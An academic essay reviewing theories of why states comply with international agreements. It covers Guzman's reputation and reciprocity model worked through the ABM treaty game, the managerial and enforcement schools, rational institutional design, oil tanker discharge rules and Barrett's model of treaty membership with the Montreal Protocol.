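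An agreement can change conduct through signalling even between two states that both prefer mutual restraint. But this works only if the fear of losing their reputation keeps enough states that plan to cheat from signing. When a secret lead is very valuable, such a state may decide that the lead is worth the damage to its reputation and sign anyway.

Guzman also argues that the legal form of a treaty makes the signal stronger. He thinks states use treaties because breaking one also breaks the general rule that treaties must be obeyed. If they only wanted to show how serious they were, they could print their most serious agreements on red paper and their least serious on green, and skip ratification. That is plausible, but the difficulty of ratification may be informative too. A government that has won a difficult vote in parliament has shown that its promise has support at home.

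### Changing what states want

The arguments so far mostly take each government's preferences as given. Constructivists, who study how ideas and relationships shape states' interests, think agreements can change those preferences. In the version Moravcsik summarises, campaigning organisations and international networks engage officials in long discussions about how a decent government behaves. Officials eventually consider whether breaking a rule would be appropriate for a state like theirs, rather than whether following it benefits their state.

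Geisinger and Stein (2007), in *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, offer a version that departs less from Guzman's assumptions. They argue that treaties change the behaviour of rational states because states want to belong to the global community and be esteemed by it. A government can then care about esteem as it does about money or security. The treaty changes which actions earn esteem, and so changes the payoffs, without having to alter the government's basic goals.

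The deeper kind of change would make Guzman's claim hard to test. Suppose two states competing for the same territory sign a treaty to leave it alone, and two generations later neither wants it. An observer would see a treaty that only records shared preferences, and might conclude that it never mattered. Repealing it at that point might change nothing, but the states might still be competing if they had never signed it.

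Even the promise of peace between Canada and the United States may record a preference that earlier agreements helped create. American troops invaded Canada in 1812, so the two countries' present lack of interest in fighting developed over time. Trade, the growth of American power and a common language may also have contributed, and we can't tell from the peace alone how much each of these mattered.

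Guzman answers constructivists that their models are promising but cannot yet supply basic assumptions from which to predict what states will do, so he would use those models to supplement models of rational self-interest. This is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but it is not evidence that preferences stay fixed. Moravcsik's findings challenge constructivists more directly. Established democracies opposed binding human rights rules, which we would not expect if they had persuaded the rest of Europe to accept them. But Moravcsik studied how the convention began, and it could still have changed what governments wanted in the decades after they joined.

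### What survives of the claim

Guzman is right that an agreement matters only if states would act differently without it. The oxygen treaty changes nothing because everyone would breathe anyway, and a promise of peace between Canada and the United States probably adds very little today. But he is wrong if he means that agreements matter only when states wish to defect. States with no such wish may still act differently without an agreement, because they distrust each other or cannot settle on one of several acceptable arrangements.

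The effect of a proposed treaty therefore depends on what its parties would do without it, and why. If they would race only because each distrusts the other, better information may be enough to stop them. If they would clash over which arrangement to adopt, a text that picks one may be enough, even if it isn't legally binding. But if a state would gain by cheating even when it knows its partner is showing restraint, reassurance and a clear rule won't stop it unless something also reduces the gain from cheating.

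## Why a state tempted to cheat may still comply

Guzman names three consequences of a breach that can outweigh what a state gains by it: reciprocity, retaliation and damage to its reputation. Reciprocity means that the other side stops complying too. Retaliation is a punishment that also harms the state imposing it, such as a trade embargo. Damage to a state's reputation makes its later promises less credible, so other governments offer it worse terms or refuse to deal with it.

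Reciprocity is the most credible of the three. Once one side has broken a treaty, the other usually does better if it stops complying too, so carrying out a threat to stop takes no special resolve. A threat to retaliate is less credible because the punisher would be better off in the short run letting the matter go. It may punish anyway to convince others that it will do so again.

### The missile-defence game

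In *How International Law Works*, Guzman illustrates these costs with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each would have liked to be the only one with such defences, but both preferred a world without them to a race to build them. His table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

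| | The other complies | The other violates |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | −50 |
| Violate | 200 | 80 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that violates the agreement gets 200 instead of 100 if the other side complies, and 80 instead of −50 if the other side also violates. If the two states met only once, both would violate and get 80 each, although each would get 100 if both complied.

But the two governments expected to face each other for many years. Suppose each complies until the other violates, then violates forever. A state that always complies gets 100 in every period. A state that cheats gets 200 in the first period and 80 in each later period, so it gains 100 at first and then loses 20 each time.

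If cheating gains a state 100 now but loses it 20 in every later period, its choice depends on its discount rate, which measures how much less it values a payoff for each period it has to wait. At a rate of 20 percent, 120 in the next period is worth 100 now. At a rate of *r*, losing 20 in every later period is equivalent to losing 20/*r* now, just as a deposit of 100 at 20 percent interest pays 20 a period forever. The state complies if 20/*r* is at least 100, which means *r* is at most 20 percent.

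The same condition can be written with the discount factor, *δ*, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now. It equals 1/(1 + *r*), so a rate of 20 percent gives a factor of 5/6. A more patient state has a higher factor, and in this game a state complies if its *δ* is at least 5/6.

Repetition encourages compliance only if the states don't know when it will end. In a final period that both could foresee, neither could be punished later for a breach, so both would violate the agreement. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

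### Hidden breaches and decisive ones

In Guzman's example, the victim learns of the breach after one period. The following extension uses his payoffs but is not his. If cheating stays hidden for *k* periods, the cheating state gains 100 in each of them and loses 20 in every period after that. In today's value, the gains are 100(1 − *δᵏ*)/(1 − *δ*) and the losses are 20*δᵏ*/(1 − *δ*). The losses are at least as large as the gains if 120*δᵏ* ≥ 100, or *δᵏ* ≥ 5/6.

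| Periods before the other side finds out | Highest discount rate at which the state complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% |

One extra period of secrecy therefore halves the highest discount rate at which a state would still comply. A state with a rate of 10 percent would keep a treaty if breaches were discovered after one period but break it if they stayed hidden for two, even with the same payoffs in each period.

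Some breaches may also leave the victim unable to respond. A breakout is a breach meant to win a decisive advantage before the other side can act. Suppose a successful breakout leaves the cheating state with 100 or more in every later period. It then gains 100 at once and loses nothing later, so no discount rate is low enough to deter it. If its position afterwards is worth 120 a period, the state that cares most about the future has the most to gain by cheating.

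Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, model a repeated contest in which each state can invest in a technology to eliminate its rival. They work out how the states behave at every discount factor, both when elimination is cheap and when it is expensive. Guzman's table has no such cost, because neither state can remove the other from the game. Where a state can eliminate its rival, the threat of reciprocity does not deter it from doing so, because the rival would not survive to retaliate. The threatened state has to discover the preparations in time to stop them, or make the attempt unlikely to succeed.

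### What a legal promise adds

The calculation so far does not depend on law. Two governments could each decide to build no shield as long as the other built none, and a sceptic could say that repetition alone explains their restraint. Guzman answers that a state making a legal pledge reveals information about its intentions and stakes its reputation on keeping the pledge.

Information matters because a low discount rate makes compliance possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to violate, both will violate, however patient they are. Suppose both have a discount rate of 10 percent, and each thinks the other will either violate from the start or comply until someone cheats. On Guzman's payoffs, a state should begin by complying only if it puts the chance that the other will comply above about 57 percent. A credible pledge that raises its estimate from 50 percent to 70 would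 therefore lead it to comply instead of violate. This puts a patient state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same position as a state in an assurance game.

Guzman defines reputation narrowly, as a judgment about how a state has responded to its legal obligations, which others use to predict whether it will meet them in future. This is different from a reputation for being a good global citizen. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, notes that a state can keep every promise it makes and still be unpopular for refusing to make others, such as joining the International Criminal Court. Protecting one reputation can also mean harming the other, for example when a government considers using force to stop a genocide without the Security Council's permission.

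Suppose that breaking a legal promise also damages a state's reputation, so that other governments become warier of it and it loses another 10 in every later period. Cheating now loses a state 30 a period instead of 20, so a state complies at any discount rate up to 30 percent. A state with a rate of 10 percent would not have cheated even under an informal understanding, and one with a rate of 35 percent cheats either way. The legal promise changes the conduct only of states with rates between 20 and 30 percent, which are the states counted in the marginal-compliance test.

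In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) also discuss the missile treaty, but they think the legal promise matters far more than this. If there had been no treaty and the Soviet Union had built a missile shield, they expect that the United States would have built its own or made some other suitable move. If the Soviet Union had built the same shield in breach of the treaty, they argue, the response would have been hostility "across the board", and cooperation of every kind would have suffered for a long time. Their evidence is mainly American anger in 1915 at Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium, after the German chancellor had dismissed the treaty protecting it as a scrap of paper. That example shows that people can resent a broken promise as well as the harm it does, but it can't show how much of the anger was about the treaty, because Germany had also invaded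 a country.

### Mistakes or temptation

Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments often make the calculation in Guzman's game. Officials have too little time to work out each day whether a treaty still serves the state's interests, so they follow the rule until someone gives them a strong reason not to. Inside a bureaucracy, the official who argues for an outright breach has the harder case to make. The treaty also probably suits the state reasonably well, because many departments had to agree on the national position before the talks began. For one ozone treaty, the State Department had to clear the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others. Governments also feel obliged to obey the law, as people do, and Chayes and Chayes see evidence of this in the trouble governments take over a treaty's wording.

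On this view, most breaches have innocent causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, often because the negotiators could agree only on a phrase that each side could read its own way. A government may lack the inspectors, money or control over its own companies needed to comply. Or the treaty may require social and economic changes that take years. Chayes and Chayes compare these explanations to a defendant's pleas in court. If the other parties accept such an explanation, the conduct is not, strictly speaking, a violation.

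"On Compliance," by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, acknowledges that some governments break treaties deliberately and that some sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of complying. But it argues that such cases are rare. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government seriously questioned whether to keep it.

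If breaches are mostly mistakes, punishment is the wrong remedy, so members of this managerial school favour clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, financial and technical help, and openness about what each party is doing. They also object to punishment for practical reasons. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against weak countries. A state that answers a breach by breaking the treaty too may hurt parties that have done nothing wrong and start a long exchange of reprisals over a minor offence.

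Downs and colleagues answer that this evidence comes from treaties that were easy to keep. Keohane's count fits their view as well as it fits the managerial one, since governments that avoid promises they would later want to break will seldom be tempted to break the ones they make. Finding out whether enforcement matters means asking what would happen to a deeper treaty, one that required more change.

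In one model, two countries trade with each other. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. A country that cheats raises its own tariff while its partner's stays low, and the partner responds by abandoning the treaty for a fixed number of periods. The discount factor is 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

In this model, sustaining a 5 percent tariff cut takes two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Without a treaty, each country already sets the tariff that suits it best, so lowering it slightly does it little harm, while a lower tariff abroad is a clear gain. For small cuts, the treaty's benefit, which a cheat loses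 in each period of punishment, is therefore roughly proportional to the cut. But with the payoff formula that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from cheating is proportional to the square of the cut, so doubling a small cut roughly doubles that loss and quadruples the gain.

The figure of 37.19 percent depends on the chosen payoffs and is not an estimate for any real pair of countries. The general result depends less on those choices. If the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as a treaty gets deeper, the treaty needs heavier punishment. The cheating state must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, but the punishment need not be fair or match the harm to the victim. In Guzman's missile game, a state with a discount rate of 5 percent gains 100 by cheating and loses 20 in each period of punishment, so the punishment must last six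 periods.

But threats of long punishment are hard to believe. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, imagine a group of oil producers who agree to limit output and to abandon the deal permanently if anyone breaks it. One of them overproduces to pay for suppressing a rebellion, and the others carry out their threat. Some years later, its president points out that her country has already lost more than it gained, that the punishment is hurting the others too, and that everyone would be better off with a new agreement. The others will probably accept. If the members can foresee this renegotiation, the threat of permanent punishment won't deter them in the first place. The largest tariff cut that real governments could sustain would then be smaller than the model's 37.19 percent.

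Governments may also prefer weak penalties. Downs and Jones report the argument that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, did not want strict enforcement because each expected to need some temporary protection in a recession. A penalty severe enough to stop every breach would have left them worse off than one that allowed a few. The parties therefore accepted some violations in advance. These violations are deliberate, which counts against the managerial view, but they don't show that the agreement has failed.

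### What the cases show

Several trade disputes seem to have come more from temptation than from misunderstanding. European subsidies to oilseed producers, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus all served politically influential groups at home. Downs and colleagues find little evidence that these governments misunderstood what their partners expected or were unable to do it. They also note that the United States retaliated or publicly threatened to in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994.

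Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996 that eleven international fishing commissions had issued rules that nobody enforced strongly, and that compliance had been poor until recently. The rich countries that broke the rules most could have afforded the high cost of monitoring boats, but they saw little reason to make their own crews obey limits that other countries' crews were likely to ignore. Compliance improved after coastal states gained control of the waters up to 200 miles from their shores, where they could enforce rules themselves.

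Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for stability and then pump the oily water out at sea. An international agreement limited these discharges from 1954, but for more than two decades tankers released between about three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for the water. These tanks cost money and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect.

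The managerial school credits this success to clear rules and openness, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks but can't watch it across an ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could also detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. The visible equipment and the heavier penalty were introduced together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Neither would probably have worked as well alone, because inspections would have deterred few owners if nothing could be done about a missing tank, and the power to detain ships would have been of little use against discharges that nobody saw.

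Guzman's game leads to the same conclusion. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces what the cheat can expect to gain. In the game, cutting the time before discovery from five periods to one raises the tolerable discount rate from 3.7 percent to 20 percent, but only because the other side stops complying once it finds out. If the victim went on complying, the cheat would collect 200 a period even after being discovered.

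The managerial account is probably right about most breaches, if only because most treaties deal with matters on which states gain little by cheating. It is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a strongly tempted rival will comply. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined, but they add that governments know far less about how to produce such changes than about how to punish cheating.

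### How far a bad reputation spreads

Guzman relies on reputation more than most theorists do, because it can encourage compliance where reciprocity is weak and no state wants the burden of retaliating. Reputation has the most effect if breaching one treaty makes a state less welcome in treaties of all kinds, but Downs and Jones doubt that the damage spreads that widely.

States have been compared to a teenager who says he is an expert programmer, gets a job building a website and fails at it. A customer who has just met him may decide he is untrustworthy and not let him look after her house. A customer who has known him for years, and has seen him do other jobs faithfully, will conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks. Governments have known each other for a long time and can see that the same state keeps some kinds of promise better than others, so it would be foolish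 for them to judge it by its average record.

How hard it is for a state to comply also changes over time, and differently for different treaties. A recession may make it harder for a government to keep tariffs low or repay loans, but not change how it treats prisoners. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should lower other governments' trust only in agreements that the same kinds of shock would make harder to keep and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state that gives up a valuable treaty when complying becomes harder would probably also give up a less valuable one under similar pressure, but a state that drops a minor treaty may still keep a major one.

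If states have several reputations rather than one, reputation best protects powerful states from being cheated when a treaty's benefits can be withheld from a state that cheats. Because trade with a large economy is so valuable, a partner will accept high costs before it breaks a promise to that economy, while it may drop a deal with a small country at the first difficulty. New states have the most reason to protect their reputations, because others know little else about them. But there are few new states, and once they have a record they acquire several reputations like other states.

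States sometimes punish a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections. Downs and Jones argue that such sanctions are coercion rather than a sign of lost trust. Governments that had lost trust in Iraq would have cut back cooperation where they were most exposed to an Iraqi breach, but the states that imposed sanctions chose the cuts that would hurt Iraq most. They had used the same method against apartheid South Africa, when no treaty was at issue.

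Guzman would classify such sanctions as retaliation, though the label may not matter to a state deciding whether to cheat. But sanctions also harm the state that imposes them, and governments use them selectively. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but it did not threaten to exclude China from environmental or arms agreements, and most other states made no threats.

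Downs and Jones also say that the literature contains almost no clear examples of a breach in one area ruining a state's reputation in every other. This is fairly strong evidence against a single, general reputation, because such an effect should be visible. It is weaker evidence against Guzman's version, in which the damage is greatest in areas close to the breach and smaller in those further away. In the missile game, a reputational loss of 10 a period raised the tolerable discount rate from 20 percent to 30. If the damage reached only other security agreements and the loss fell to 2, the rate would be 22 percent.

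Breaking one agreement may not always affect a state's reputation for keeping others in the same way. Brewster gives the example of a Green party that wins an election. Other governments might expect it to keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor, but to be less reliable about a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. If it broke the trade agreement, they would learn what the new government wants, but very little about its respect for law.

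### Leaders and the states they lead

Brewster argues that Guzman overstates how much reputation restrains states because he treats the state as a single, long-lived actor. The people who decide whether to break a state's promises usually hold office for a few years, and a government with two years left has little reason to care about damage that falls on its successors.

Under Guzman's payoffs, a state that breaches gains 100 at once and loses 20 in each later period, so even a government that doesn't discount the future must stay in office for five more periods before its losses equal its gain. If a period is a year, a president who cheats in the first year of a four-year term will have lost only 60 by the end of it. A dictator with no fixed term who doesn't discount the future also does better by cheating if the chance of losing power in each period is more than one in six.

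Political parties outlast their leaders, but Brewster points out that they also have to win elections. An observer also cannot judge a leader's patience from how long he stayed in office, because he may have expected to leave sooner. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election.

But short horizons don't always favour cheating. In the missile game the gain comes at once and the losses later, whereas a real missile shield takes years to design and build. A government near the end of its term would therefore bear the losses from the breach and leave the gain to its successor. Brewster's argument applies best to breaches that bring quick rewards, such as a tariff before an election.

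A change of government also affects what other states learn from a breach. Many commentators held that the Bush administration damaged America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions in its treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. If foreign governments blamed that administration's views, a new president could repair much of the damage quickly. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, the damage might last whatever policy a president adopted. Presidents would then have little reason to behave well for the sake of reputation, because good behaviour couldn't improve it. Reputation deters a leader most when other states remember a breach after the next election but still believe the country can behave differently.

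Brewster's broadest criticism is that Guzman gives no way to measure reputational costs. Someone can always attribute a state's compliance to fear for its reputation and its cheating to too little fear, so no observation could prove the theory wrong. Downs and Jones identify a related error in other research. Scholars who find cooperation without central enforcement often credit reputation, when the parties may only have feared that their partners would stop complying. The mistake matters in practice because publicising breaches worldwide should increase reputational pressure, but it adds little if the only response that matters comes from a partner who already knows.

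### When there are many parties

Reciprocity works best between two states. If one member of a fishing treaty overfishes, the others can overfish in return, but this harms the members that have kept their word and further depletes the stock. Retaliation, by contrast, can fail because each state waits for another to punish the cheat. Suppose that one of ten states cheats, and that punishing it would restore compliance, which is worth 2 to each of the other nine. If any one of them could punish it at a loss of 3 to itself, the nine together would gain a net 15, but the state that acted would end up 1 worse off.

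Goldsmith and Posner are therefore sceptical that treaties can solve genuine collective action problems among many states. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman calls this one of their two most controversial claims. The other is that customary law has no independent influence on what states do. He remarks that not much international law would be left if both were true.

In his 2008 book, Guzman argues that reputation gives states another reason to comply. Every member of a treaty can lower its opinion of a state that cheats without spending money or retaliating, for example by overfishing in return. The more members there are, the more potential partners the cheating state stands to lose. He thinks this can explain the cooperation we observe even over public goods, such as a stable climate, which nobody can withhold from those who don't contribute.

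Brewster replies that acting on a lower opinion of a country can defeat the purpose of the treaty. If a country misses its emissions target, the other parties could shut it out of the next climate agreement or admit it only on harsher terms, but that would be worse for the climate than overlooking the breach. They may do better to keep the country in by offering it aid or an easier target. The same problem arises with a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which also needs as many members as it can get. Reputation can therefore enforce these treaties only if a country that breaks one also loses something in another field, and Downs and Jones think it uncommon for reputational damage to spread in this way. Exclusion is rare even within a single field. Brewster notes that when a new human rights treaty opens, even the most abusive governments are usually welcome to sign it.

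This is a serious objection to Guzman's optimism, but it doesn't establish Goldsmith and Posner's claim. The oil tanker rules belong to a treaty with many parties and protect a sea that all of them share. They worked because a single port could punish a single ship without waiting for anyone else and with little loss to itself. A treaty can overcome the problem of many parties if it lets individual members penalise violators in this way. The sceptics have a stronger case where no such penalty exists, as with a large country's total emissions.

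### When the stakes are high

In his 2002 article *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, Guzman concluded that international law works best when the stakes are modest and is unlikely to affect arms agreements. Six years later, however, he used an arms agreement as his main example of how states come to comply.

The two positions are compatible if one separates reciprocity from reputation. Suppose the stakes in the missile game were a hundred times as large. A state would gain 10,000 from a breach and lose 2,000 in each later period because the other side would stop complying. The ratio is unchanged, so reciprocity still holds the two states to the treaty at any discount rate up to 20 percent. But if the damage to a cheating state's reputation is still worth only 10 a period, it raises that limit to just 20.1 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original game. States may well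 restrain their most dangerous weapons because they fear each other's response, with the legal promise adding almost nothing to that fear.

This result assumes that reputational damage doesn't grow with the stakes. Chayes and Chayes would disagree, since they expect the breach of a fundamental treaty to damage relations of every kind. Downs and Jones give them some support, arguing that a state that breaks an agreement it values highly also casts doubt on the many it values less. But they also expect the damage to be confined to agreements that face similar pressures, which for a missile treaty would mostly be other security agreements. A government that expected a missile shield to make it safe without such agreements would have little reason to care about that damage.

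## How the design of an agreement is fitted to the problem

Negotiators cannot make a government more patient, but they can often change how soon its partners discover a breach, what it loses by one, and which states belong to the agreement at all. According to the theory of rational design, states choose these features to suit the problem they face. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal set out the theory in 2001, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They divide an agreement's design into five features:

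- membership, or who may join
- scope, or which issues the agreement covers
- centralization, or how far a single body performs important tasks such as collecting information and judging disputes
- control, mainly the voting rules
- flexibility, or how the terms can adjust to new circumstances

They also describe the problem the states face. It has an enforcement side, which is the strength of the incentive to cheat, and a distribution side, which is how far states disagree over which of several acceptable deals to adopt. The number of states and the inequalities among them also matter. States may be uncertain about what others are doing, what others want, or what will follow from everyone's choices. Sixteen conjectures connect these aspects of the problem to the five features.

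| As this grows | States are expected to choose |
|---|---|
| Incentive to cheat | Fewer members, more issues, more centralization |
| Disagreement over terms | More members, more issues, more flexibility |
| Number of states | More issues, more centralization, less control for each state, less flexibility |
| Inequality among contributors | More unequal control |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralization |
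| Uncertainty about preferences | Stricter membership |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralization, more control for each state, more flexibility |

### Cheating and uncertainty

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by the lowest discount factor at which states would still cooperate. In Guzman's missile-defence game, that threshold was 5/6. The threshold depends on the issue rather than the government, so negotiators can try to lower it.

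One way to discourage defection is to widen the agreement's scope. If the United States is tempted to tax European wine, it may hold back because Europe could tax American beef. Suppose the two states in the missile game also have a trade deal, and breaking it would gain either state 10 but lose it 20 in every later period. If a breach of either agreement ended both, a state that cheated would break both at once, gaining 110 and then losing 40 a period, so the pair would hold at discount rates up to 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for the missile treaty alone. The danger of linking is that a state with a discount rate of 50 percent would break both agreements, whereas it would have kept the trade deal by itself.

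The case for restricting membership is that a club can deny its benefits to states that don't contribute their share, and that each extra member is another state that might cheat. If two states can punish a third only by suspending cooperation between themselves, they may do better to leave the third out. A state can also signal what it wants by meeting demanding entry requirements, such as the changes to domestic rules that the World Trade Organization requires before an applicant can join.

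Centralization helps most when states can't see what others are doing. Without any power to coerce, a central body can report breaches, judge whether they were deliberate, and determine whether a later tariff is authorised retaliation or a new breach. For example, under the 1998 convention against bribing foreign officials, national courts try the companies, and a central inspection system checks that governments are policing their own firms.

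Flexible terms address a different fear, that an agreement will turn out badly in ways no one could foresee. No one knows how much oil lies under the Spratly Islands, which several Asian states claim, so a permanent division could be a terrible bargain for one of them. A state with this fear may sign only if it can renegotiate or leave.

### How the conjectures fared

Eight studies in the same collection compared the conjectures with cases ranging from air fares to prisoners of war. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) reports that nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. The conjecture that uncertainty about the state of the world leads to more flexible agreements held in all five tests.

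The conjectures about cheating did much worse, failing four of their eight tests. The idea that enforcement problems lead to restricted membership failed all three of its tests. If German factories dump chemicals into a river that flows to the Netherlands, an agreement that leaves Germany out is useless to the Dutch. States also rarely expel members that break the rules.

Koremenos and colleagues conclude that much of what scholars call an enforcement problem is really uncertainty, which better information may be enough to resolve. When a state does want to cheat, the agreement has to change its incentives, and they found only one example of that among the eight studies.

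Eight hand-picked studies are a weak test, and Koremenos later built a much better one from treaties registered with the United Nations. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

| Provision | How common it is in the sample |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Just over half of agreements |
| Dispute settlement | About half; under a third of environmental agreements and about twice that share of human rights agreements |
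| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements; far fewer environmental and security ones |
| Withdrawal clause | The average agreement has one |
| Escape clause | The average agreement has none |

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) had one team code the design of each agreement and a separate team judge the problem it addressed, so that knowing the design could not influence the judgment of the problem. Among the first 145 agreements, the second team found an enforcement problem in only 27 percent and uncertainty about the state of the world in 66 percent. If these judgments are right, nearly three quarters of the agreements gave no state a strong reason to cheat. Downs and his colleagues suspected roughly this when they doubted the favorable findings about compliance.

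The coders had to infer the problem from background research, sometimes from thin evidence. They classified a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them as addressing an enforcement problem, because weaker rules on waste water would have saved towns and factories money. That is plausible, but another researcher might think that two friendly neighbours had little to fear from each other.

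Koremenos finds that treaties which need a punishment clause to keep states cooperating usually have one. Whether states delegate monitoring to an outside body depends on uncertainty about behaviour combined with an incentive to cheat, not on uncertainty alone. A missing clause may therefore not be a defect. *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* (Koremenos 2007) argues that rational design explains both halves. States leave a clause out when the situation does not require it or, as Koremenos (2014) adds, when another provision serves the same purpose. This may be why security treaties rarely have punishment clauses, since a state that breaks an arms agreement already has to fear the weapons its rival will build in response.

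Environmental treaties offer a more direct test of whether harder promises come with stronger enforcement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reviews fifty that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. Downs and his colleagues scored each treaty for enforcement and depth, and found that deeper treaties tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

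The relationship is strong, but the depth score makes it hard to interpret. Downs measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since the treaty was signed, not by how much change the treaty required. States may have added enforcement because they were promising a lot, or the enforcement may have produced the change. The score also counts some change that would have happened anyway, because its baseline is conduct at the time of signing. Downs calls the measure crude and recommends a good deal of scepticism.

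He is more convincing when he says that rare punishment is not evidence that punishment is useless. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so a treaty with an effective deterrent and a treaty that no state wants to break can both have no sanctions on record.

### Tankers and the choice of rule

The oil tanker rules come closer to an experiment than anything in these samples. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares limits on what a crew could discharge at sea, such as 60 litres of oil per mile, with rules on what equipment an owner had to install. The equipment was either separate tanks for ballast water or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil, which leaves less residue to dump.

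Both kinds of rule applied to the same industry, and for some years at the same time. General causes such as greener public opinion or American pressure therefore can't easily explain why owners obeyed one kind while crews often ignored the other.

Even if an aircraft spotted an illegal slick, someone had to prove which ship had left it, and the country where the ship was registered had to prosecute. An owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment had to find a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and all of them had reasons to refuse. This prevented most violations before the ship was launched, so the threat of detention in port had to deter only the few that remained.

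Mitchell also considered whether owners would have bought the equipment without the rule. Many probably would have bought the system for washing tanks with crude oil, because it recovers cargo they can sell. Separate ballast tanks brought owners no such benefit, and it is hard to see why they would otherwise have installed them. By the marginal-compliance test, the ballast tanks are about the strongest case in the literature.

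The lesson doesn't fit neatly into the five features. Governments solved the problem by changing what the treaty required, rather than who belonged to it, how members voted or what a central body did. Koremenos and colleagues do remark that states may choose particular rules partly because they are easy to monitor, but this isn't one of their conjectures. The approach also forces every owner to use the same method, even if some could cut their pollution more cheaply in another way.

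### Getting states to join

A tanker has to enter a rich country's port to unload there, which gives that country a chance to enforce a treaty's rules. Where a treaty has no similar point of control, states can avoid its burdens by staying out. Scott Barrett modelled this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and concluded that an agreement will attract many signatories only when cooperation would bring little benefit.

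Suppose a hundred identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10. Each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 4. If all of them cut, each gains 400 and pays 10.

Suppose each cut costs the country making it 10 and gives every country 4, and treaty members cut whenever it benefits them as a group. Two members would together gain only 8 from each cut, so at least three are needed. With three, each member gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would stop cutting and it would get nothing, so it stays. An outsider gets 12 without cutting and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members and delivers 3 percent of what full cooperation would.

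Now suppose each cut is worth only 0.15 to every country. A group needs at least 67 members before cutting is worthwhile, so a treaty with 67 members collapses if one leaves. The treaty therefore has 67 members and delivers 67 percent of the possible gain, but the possible gain is only 5 per country, compared with 390 before.

| Value of each cut to every country | Members | Possible gain per country | Share achieved |
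|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 390 | 3% |
| 0.15 | 67 | 5 | 67% |

When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members will carry on without a state that leaves, so leaving is safe. In the model, members can't punish outsiders or pay them to join, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol did both.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later restricted exports to non-members and trade in products containing CFCs. In 1990 the members added a fund through which rich countries would pay poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. China and India, which had stayed out until then, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

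Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that the trade restrictions changed the kind of game countries were playing. To illustrate with the numbers above, suppose again that a cut costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 4. Suppose also that trade with any other country is worth 0.2, and that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. A country that joins bears the net cost of its cut and loses its trade with outsiders, but gains trade with members. It does better by staying out until 65 others have joined, after which it and every remaining country do better by joining. Beyond that point the treaty needs no further punishment, because a country that left would lose most of its trade.

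The negotiators therefore had to make sure that the treaty had broad participation from the start. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The payments were for countries for which trade alone wasn't enough reason to join. Unlike a penalty, they let a poor country that would rather have cheap refrigerators than a thicker ozone layer join without being worse off.

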